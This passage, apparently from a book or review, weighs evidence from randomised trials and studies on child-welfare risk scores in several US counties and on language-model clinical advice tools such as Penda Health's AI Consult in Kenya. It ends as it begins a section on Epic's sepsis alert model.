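The screener sees a score from 1 to 20. Like the 1-to-10 scores in Swedish mammography screening, this score is a rank, and the probability it corresponds to differs from place to place. Two Colorado counties had similar tools, but a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal within two years in one and 35% in the other.

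In Allegheny, some scores also set a default decision:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | | The score | None |

Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. In an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it can't directly influence the decision to remove a child.

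### When the screen showed the wrong score

During the tool's first year, a technical fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and published a comparison in 2020. Screeners had followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and their decisions matched the corrected scores more closely than the displayed ones.

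This is a natural experiment because no researcher chose which families would get a wrong score. It shows that the screeners did not simply follow the tool's recommendations. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which was evidently enough for them to avoid acting on many of the wrong scores.

However, the screeners may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Suppose a family should have scored 6 but the screen showed 18. A screener who ignored the tool, heard nothing alarming from the caller and found little in the records would screen the family out, as the correct score would have suggested. The same result could therefore come from screeners who caught errors or from screeners who ignored the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation, since screeners' decisions moved closer to the model's predictions after the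 county introduced the tool. Screeners most likely gave the score some weight, but less when it clashed with what they knew.

These findings do not show whether children were better off. The study compared decisions with a corrected prediction of removal, which can still be wrong about a particular child, and it did not measure whether children in the overridden cases later came to harm. Many of the errors were mild, and this was the tool's first year, when staff were still used to working without it. The radiologists with clot-detection software rejected far fewer of its findings by their second year.

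Overrides work as a safeguard only if staff have independent information and feel free to use it. Some Allegheny screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They didn't know which data went into the score or how much each item counted, and some re-ran the tool with slightly different data to find out.

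### A randomised trial in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills's trial covered 4,681 children in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. When a family was first reported, the software randomly assigned it to one of two groups. In one group, the team could look up each child's score after hearing the allegation. In the other, the score was never available, even if the family was reported again during the trial. Teams did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

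The model, from the same developers as Allegheny's, predicts removal within two years and has an AUC of 0.76. It uses the family's history with the agency but not race, ethnicity, disability or the current allegation. The teams could look up nearly everything it used, and they also knew what the caller had just said.

To measure harm, the researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records. They had chosen six measures in advance: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment.

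| | Score unavailable | Score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the combined measure | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |

All six measures were lower when teams had access to the score, though none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. Injury admissions were 21% lower. An index combining all six measures was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse off on this index than those who did not.

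The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers had not decided in advance how to combine the measures, and simply counting the relevant hospital visits gives a p-value of 0.10. They also had not planned the comparison of the worst 1%, which rests on about 20 fewer children. For 11% of the children in the group with access, the score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. These children fared about the same as the control group, which is reassuring.

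### Better choices without following the score

Teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children when they had the tool, although that is how one would expect it to help. They screened in about 30% of children with or without the tool, and were about as likely to investigate a child with a low score as one with a high score.

In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the tool made teams less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. They have since traced this pattern to 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that did not look at the scores, and it disappears when those children are excluded.

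Staff can have sensible reasons not to follow the score. Colorado law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids one if the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and 30% of children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. Another visit might add little, even if the child was at high risk.

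The teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children whose referrals the agency screened out, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool, although this difference was only marginally significant. Randomisation should have made the two groups equally vulnerable at the start, and the agency did not investigate these children. If the difference is real, the teams with the tool must have been better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6% in the group without the tool.

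Grimon and Mills think the score changed what the teams talked about. Because it summarised a long and disorganised history, people could spend less effort searching records and more on the new allegation, which the score did not take into account. With the tool, discussion notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention topics such as siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

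This explanation fits the results, but the changes in wording are small, and notes are an imperfect record of what people were thinking. The researchers also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted teams to consider the family's history.

The social workers knew that their tool summarised the past and that only they had heard the allegation. That may have made it easier for them to avoid counting the same evidence twice than it was for the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, who seem to have made that mistake.

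### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, because the law did not allow this. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

To compare the teams with a rule that used the score alone, the researchers used actual outcomes for children on whom the team and the rule agreed. For children whom only the team had investigated, they assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For children whom only the rule would have picked, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Teams with the tool still did slightly better than the rule unless investigations have implausibly large effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides good evidence that teams did better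 with the score than without it, and weaker evidence that they did better than the score alone.

The researchers also asked whether a default like Allegheny's would have helped. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whose referrals the teams screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring an investigation might have protected some of them. With the tool, the figure was 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference), so the teams had apparently found most of the children in danger without a rule.

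### Why another referral may not mean more harm

The Larimer trial found no significant change in how often people reported the same children again. This looks inconsistent with the hospital results, but repeat reports are an ambiguous measure of harm.

A new referral happens only when somebody notices a child and decides to call. A child who sees a teacher, a nurse and a social worker every week has more chances of being reported than a child who sees none of them, even if the second child is in greater danger. An investigation that puts a family in contact with services could therefore lead to more referrals while making the child safer. Some referrals are also unfounded, and some abuse is never reported.

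The Larimer data weakly suggest this. With the tool, referrals from the police, who tend to be reliable reporters, fell by 12.5% and those from education staff rose by 7.6%, though either change could easily be due to chance.

Evaluations have this problem too, because a child whom nobody reports may be safe or may be harmed without anyone noticing. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted an Allegheny decision to screen out a child as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

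### A second trial, in Northampton County

The other trial took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and in the trial they received a risk score alongside the standard case records.

These supervisors did act on the score. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and went into foster care more often, while little changed for those at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened in decisions or outcomes.

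| | Larimer County | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams of about five social workers | Supervisors |
| Decision | Whether to investigate a reported family | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Effect at high scores | No more investigations than before | More services and foster placements |
| Main evidence on children's safety | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later referrals |
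| Later referrals | No significant change | Fewer |

The two trials suggest that a score can help in different ways. In Northampton, the children the model ranked highest received more help and more intervention when staff had the score. The score seems to have improved people's judgement in Larimer without moving their decisions closer to the model's ranking. This could be because supervisors looking for cases that need attention can use a ranking more directly than a team that has just heard a specific allegation.

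The fall in referrals in Northampton is also harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. Foster care may have protected the children, but neighbours and teachers have less reason to report parents whose child no longer lives at home, whether or not the removal was necessary. Hospital records, as in Larimer, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The county has also given its tool's score more authority. LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co* describes a county demonstration at which officials said that the staff who first review a report don't see the score. If they decide against an investigation, a supervisor runs the file through the tool. If the score is between 1 and 8, the matter ends without the supervisor having to read the file. The score then replaces the second human review, much as AITIC's low scores replaced the reading of a mammogram. The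 trial may have used a different arrangement.

### Counties where little changed

Other evaluations have found much smaller effects. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) ran a randomised trial of a tool very similar to Larimer's in Douglas County, Colorado. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's effect on decisions as unexpectedly modest. An earlier report on the trial estimated that the tool cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and Grimon and Mills note that the sample was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. The trial also assigned the tool to teams day by day, so a family reported twice could be in both groups.

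Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in which the Douglas teams discussed 207 referrals, some with the score and some without. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their view, they said the model put too much weight on old history or didn't account for the circumstances. Nobody objected to the tool in principle, but the researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision.

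In both the Douglas transcripts and the Larimer trial, social workers rarely did what the score suggested, but the two studies lead to different conclusions about whether the score helped anyway. A subtle shift in attention like the one Grimon and Mills propose would be hard to spot in a transcript, because people can change their minds without saying so. The Douglas recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and teams might have found better uses for it later.

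But a tool's influence doesn't always grow as staff gain experience with it. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large western county where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. They compared about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk referrals and gave some families a less intrusive form of follow-up. Decisions on higher-risk referrals did not change, and the effects faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of Allegheny's tool, so bias against such tools is unlikely to explain these weak results.

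Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* covers 121 American counties and examines tools that staff use once an investigation has begun. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise the results as narrower racial gaps, possibly more intervention in poor families, and no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments.

### Racial gaps with and without a score

Any racial bias in a risk model should be compared with the bias of people deciding without it, who already treat similar children differently. Critics often fear that a model trained on past decisions will reproduce that bias. In a study of more than 200,000 allegations, Baron and Doyle found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. The gap was concentrated among children at risk, so part of the problem may be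 that agencies leave white children in dangerous homes.

Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of this disparity, and investigators accounted for the rest. Even a tool that eliminated the screeners' share would therefore leave at least 81% of the disparity.

In Allegheny County, the gap in screening between Black and white children shrank after the county introduced the tool. Among the highest-risk referrals, the investigation rate had been 10.6 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, and this difference fell to 1.8 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues, using referrals that the tool did not affect as a comparison, estimated that the overall screening gap fell by 46%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, using a different method on the county's data, estimated a 32% reduction.

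The gap in removals among investigated families also narrowed, from 4.3 points to 1.2. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't have affected their decisions directly. Screeners may have sent them a different mix of families, or something else may have changed. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes the improvement to both the tool and the policy and practice changes around it.

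A gap between Black and white families can also close without making Black families better off, for example if an agency investigates more white families unnecessarily. The campaign group NCCPR (2019), which opposes needless removals of children, accepts that the gap in opening cases narrowed in Allegheny but condemns how it happened.

In Larimer, the tool seemed to prevent some unnecessary investigations of Black children. Teams without it were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

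Differences in harm also shrank by an estimated 50% to 80% between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result because of a mistake in how a statistical command handled the data.

### Objections to the scores

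The US government is encouraging more agencies to adopt these tools. According to Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), a federal issue brief promotes them and the Children's Bureau is funding demonstration projects. Objections to the tools go beyond their accuracy.

One concern is that the scores are based on records of past surveillance. A family that has relied on public services, or that neighbours and officials have reported before, has a longer record than one that has paid for private help. If agencies once watched some communities too closely, their records will make families in those communities look riskier. Parents, lawyers and social workers raised this concern in discussion groups run by Stapleton and colleagues, and some participants would rather have given the tool's budget to families.

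Defenders can reply that the scores also predict harm that agencies did not record. In Larimer, children with higher scores had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, and this held across the main racial, gender and income groups. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real danger, but it doesn't show that they are equally fair to everyone. If the agency had followed the scores automatically, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than social workers did without the tool. There was no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children more than teams using the tool did.

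Disability raises a similar problem. An Associated Press investigation found that Allegheny's tool may flag parents with disabilities more often, and the US Department of Justice was investigating, according to LehighValleyNews.com. Disabled parents may use more public services, and records of that use could raise their scores even if they look after their children well. Larimer's model leaves out disability, but this only partly solves the problem because other data can still be related to it.

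NCCPR objects to the number of false alarms. Even in Larimer, 52 of every 100 children with the highest score would not be expected to enter foster care within two years. Such a score would be far too unreliable to justify taking a child away, but it may be good enough to justify a visit, depending on how one weighs an unnecessary investigation against a missed child. Allegheny County DHS also argues that the realistic alternative is often a paper checklist, and cites a comparison from California. Of the 7% of children whom a model ranked as most at risk, 74.9% later went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked by the state's existing checklist.

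Families have little recourse when they think a score is wrong. The Associated Press reported that Allegheny families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they can't be sure what part the tool played in their case. Screeners may override the tool, and investigators decide without it, but a screener can only correct an error that is visible from the call or the records. A parent might know that an old allegation was false or that an entry belonged to somebody else, but has no chance to say so before the agency decides whether to investigate.

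## Language models advising clinicians: the AI Consult trial in Kenya

AI Consult, a tool at a chain of Kenyan clinics, uses a large language model to read the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and point out possible mistakes. It checks decisions while the clinician is making them, whereas a child-protection score summarises a family's past before staff decide what to do.

The chain, Penda Health, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. They treat everything from colds to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask.

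### A traffic light behind the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult works. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. Each time the clinician finishes typing in a field and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action within about three seconds.

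| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on |

Only a red alert interrupts the visit. The clinician must look at the advice but doesn't have to follow it. If the clinician changes the plan, the software runs the check again, and the colour usually improves if the change dealt with the problem.

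Penda arrived at this design largely by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. The first interface also showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick shows that the check has finished, which avoids some of the confusion that a blank caused in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

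Penda set the boundary between yellow and red in AI Consult's prompt (the model's written instructions), using definitions and examples rather than a numerical threshold. Missing vital signs, for instance, are rated red. Gaps in the patient's history were also rated red at first, but this set off so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule.

A service can check afterwards whether the colours match real mistakes, although nobody can derive a boundary like this from the harms of misses and false alarms, as Elkan's rule does. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. The colours therefore rank visits reasonably well for diagnosis and treatment, but errors were still common in green visits. For the choice of tests, the physicians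 found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

### A month in which little changed

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits, handled by 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

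At first the tool hardly changed what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check on some part of the record was red. This share began at 35% to 40% in both groups, although Penda's reviewers thought the red alerts were generally sound. Clinicians were either not seeing the alerts or not acting on them.

In March, Penda began coaching clinicians. A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback, and managers told clinicians how their left-in-red rate compared with others'. They also encouraged clinicians to write their notes during the visit, since advice about a drug comes too late once the patient has collected it. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

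Over the whole period, 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the group with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. The later reductions were between five and six fewer diagnostic errors and about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda also made the software faster and rewrote its prompts during the first month, so the study can't separate these effects.

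The coaching rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, which they could do either by giving better care or by writing a fuller note. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. History-taking improved the most, but a reviewer can judge it only from what the clinician wrote down. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the alerts, though the clinicians may partly have learned what to write.

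The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped to analyse the results.

### The randomised trial

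A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that it randomised clinicians, each with a cluster of patients, rather than individual patients.

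Research assistants phoned the patients after three days and again after 14. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group a patient was in, then decided which patients had had a "treatment failure". This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, suffering harm from an error such as a missed diagnosis, and dying.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
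|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was higher with it, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the tool group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. In a hypothetical example with two clinics, the tool reduces the failure rate from 3% to 2.5% at the first and from 1% to 0.8% at the second. If 70% of the tool group but only 30% of the control group attend the first clinic, the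 overall failure rate is 2.0% with the tool and 1.6% without it, even though the tool helps at both clinics.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures and notes that it was not statistically significant. There was no such decrease in the unadjusted counts, so the figure depends entirely on the statistical adjustment. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

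The panel rated 2,000 notes. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note.

### How notes can improve when outcomes don't

Most mistakes in primary care do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks. The figures from the first study imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of patients who answered the phone were not feeling better eight days later. Many patients have minor infections and recover even if the clinician prescribes the wrong drug.

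This makes any benefit very hard to detect. Suppose that every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and that the tool prevented 13% of them, as the first study might suggest. The failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering, a trial would need about 130,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall by half, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

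Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, the visit would have counted as a success in a trial like this one.

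But the trial also measured some decisions directly, and found little improvement there either. Clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. They gave antibiotics to 76% of the feverish patients under review with the tool and 79% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients, but the blood pressure comparison involved nearly 5,600, so a large benefit there should have been visible. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

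Reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into them. The reviewers' ratings may therefore partly reflect better writing. A note that lists the right follow-up advice will score well even if the clinician rushed through that advice with the patient.

Clinical officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28%. This looks like automation neglect, and it may help explain why the effect on patients was small. The trial did not add incentives to follow the advice, whereas in the first study the benefit grew after intensive coaching.

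The first study had also only just ended at nearly the same clinics, so some of the clinical officers in the control group had probably spent the previous 11 weeks using the tool. If they had learned anything from it, the two groups would differ less.

Neither study measured how well the model would have done alone, so neither can show that clinicians and the model do better together than either would alone. A fair test would be difficult, since the model depends on a clinical officer to question and examine the patient. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

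### Asking a doctor who saw the same patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who read notes and people who see patients agree about a language model's advice. Their study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, covered 660 patients seen by community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback on it from a language model, and could then revise it. These plans were only for the study. A physician independently examined each patient, provided the actual treatment, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

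The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in almost as many of the revised plans (63%) as the original ones (64%). The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed drug (36% compared with 38%), but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

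Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients were much more impressed. They had also read the physician's notes and the test results, but had not met the patients.

| Plans with an error, same 59 patients | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors reading the notes | 63% | 48% |
| Physicians who saw the patient | 93% | 90% |

Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients whose plans the on-site physicians had rated as especially harmful or as greatly changed by the feedback, so these percentages do not describe patients in general. The two groups of doctors disagreed mostly about people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors saw more value in the additional care the model had recommended for these patients. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the on-site physicians may have known that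 a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the pills. A study's results may depend on which kind of reviewer it uses, and both Kenyan studies relied on people who read notes.

Laboratory results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, an improvement. They also ordered 27 more anaemia tests, of which only one was positive. That 4% rate was lower than the 11% among all patients in the anaemia comparison, so the feedback did not direct these tests to the right people.

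In one case, the model advised a health worker to confirm that a malaria test was positive before giving treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug happened to be right.

Health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. Just over half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The researchers' figures imply that health workers followed 37% of the changes that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Leaving the decision to health workers limited how much advice was adopted but did little to improve the quality of the advice they adopted.

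Abaluck and colleagues suspected that the health workers' notes lacked information the model needed, so they ran the model again with the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its advice about tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

Matching the physician is an imperfect standard, because the physicians did not order a blood test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. The health workers also knew that they were not really treating anyone, and they would normally have called in a physician for 77% of the patients. The results may therefore not apply to clinical officers, who see such patients alone every day.

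### When the advice is wrong

It would be unethical to give doctors bad advice in real clinics to see whether they notice, but Qazi and colleagues tested this with written cases in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically.

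Each physician had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
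|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but the study had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the course helped.

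Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information explains it better. A doctor who receives a false laboratory result may well make the wrong diagnosis, but few people would call that a bias towards laboratories. Similarly, a sensible doctor will give considerable weight to the answer of a model that is usually right, and will sometimes be misled.

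The experiment shows that the advice influenced the physicians, but not that it influenced them too much. To test whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine, researchers could attribute the same wrong advice to a senior colleague or a textbook for some of the participants. If physicians followed it just as often, the machine source would not be the problem. The physicians with unaltered advice had useful help on all six cases, so part of the 14-point gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Adding a group without any advice would help separate these two effects.

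If doctors trust machines too much, a hospital might help by giving them training and warnings. If they trust a usually reliable source about as much as they should, the hospital instead needs a more accurate model or a signal that identifies doubtful answers.

### A colour for doubtful advice

A trial that began in January 2026 tests a signal of that kind. Its registry record, copied by Tundra Space, describes a "behavioral nudge", a small change to the screen meant to influence how doctors use the advice without limiting their choices. The trial has 50 participants and was due to finish in August 2026. The record dates from March, before there were any results.

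When a doctor in the nudge group opens the panel with ChatGPT's recommendation, two cues appear:

- At the top is ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical datasets, so that the doctor sees how often it is right before reading its answer.
- Below that, next to the recommendation, is a coloured confidence signal for the particular case. It is red when the average confidence of an ensemble (several models or several runs) is lower than the usual accuracy.

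The second cue works only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong, which is often not true of language models. The cut-off for red may also discourage doctors from following good advice. If the usual accuracy is 90%, a recommendation with 85% confidence would be red, although it is probably right and may be better than the doctor's own guess. If the nudge only makes doctors more suspicious, they will reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Researchers therefore need to measure doctors' accuracy both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

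### Who should go first?

Another way to protect a doctor's independent judgement is to ask for it before showing the model's answer. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse, giving 70 American physicians up to six written cases each. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to give its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on each diagnosis.

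| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then the model's opinion | 82% |
| Model's opinion first, then the doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the model's help than without it, whether they saw its opinion first or gave their own first. The three-point difference between these two groups could be chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Neither group scored higher than the model alone, as is usual when the model is stronger than the person.

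These gains are larger than those in the earlier trial with 50 physicians, where access to an ordinary chatbot barely helped. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and attribute the improvement to the new instructions, since the model alone did about equally well in both trials. Their participants were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

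This experiment was not designed to measure the risk that seeing the model's answer first leads people to defer to it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI. People, even physicians, were more likely to defer to the AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

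Whether deferring to a model does harm depends on how often the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their own answer first could then revise it. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors who defer more to a model that good will usually score higher, but they would do worse with advice like that in Qazi and colleagues' experiment, where half the cases contained a planted error.

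A less obvious drawback of letting the doctor go first is that the model may copy the doctor. Everett and colleagues checked whether the model's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial ones in 58 cases. It did in 48% of cases when the model had seen the doctor's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. The researchers had told the model to ignore those answers when making its own assessment. A doctor may take the model's agreement as confirmation, even though it comes partly from the doctor's own answers.

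Software can prevent both kinds of influence by sending the model the case without the doctor's answer and withholding the model's answer until the doctor has given one. AI Consult can't work entirely this way, because its purpose is to comment on the clinician's plan. But it could have the model make a diagnosis from the history and test results before sending it the clinician's diagnosis, and raise an alert only if the two differ in a way that matters.

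## Sepsis alerts: what happens when a tool learns from its own effects

A hospital that acts on a tool's advice changes its records, because some of the patients it treats early never develop the condition that the tool predicted. If developers then use those records to judge or retrain the tool, they partly measure the effects of its earlier advice. This can happen with sepsis alerts. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and prompt antibiotics and fluids can save the patient. The early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals use software that monitors every patient's record and warns staff when the risk looks high.

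### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The company had built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

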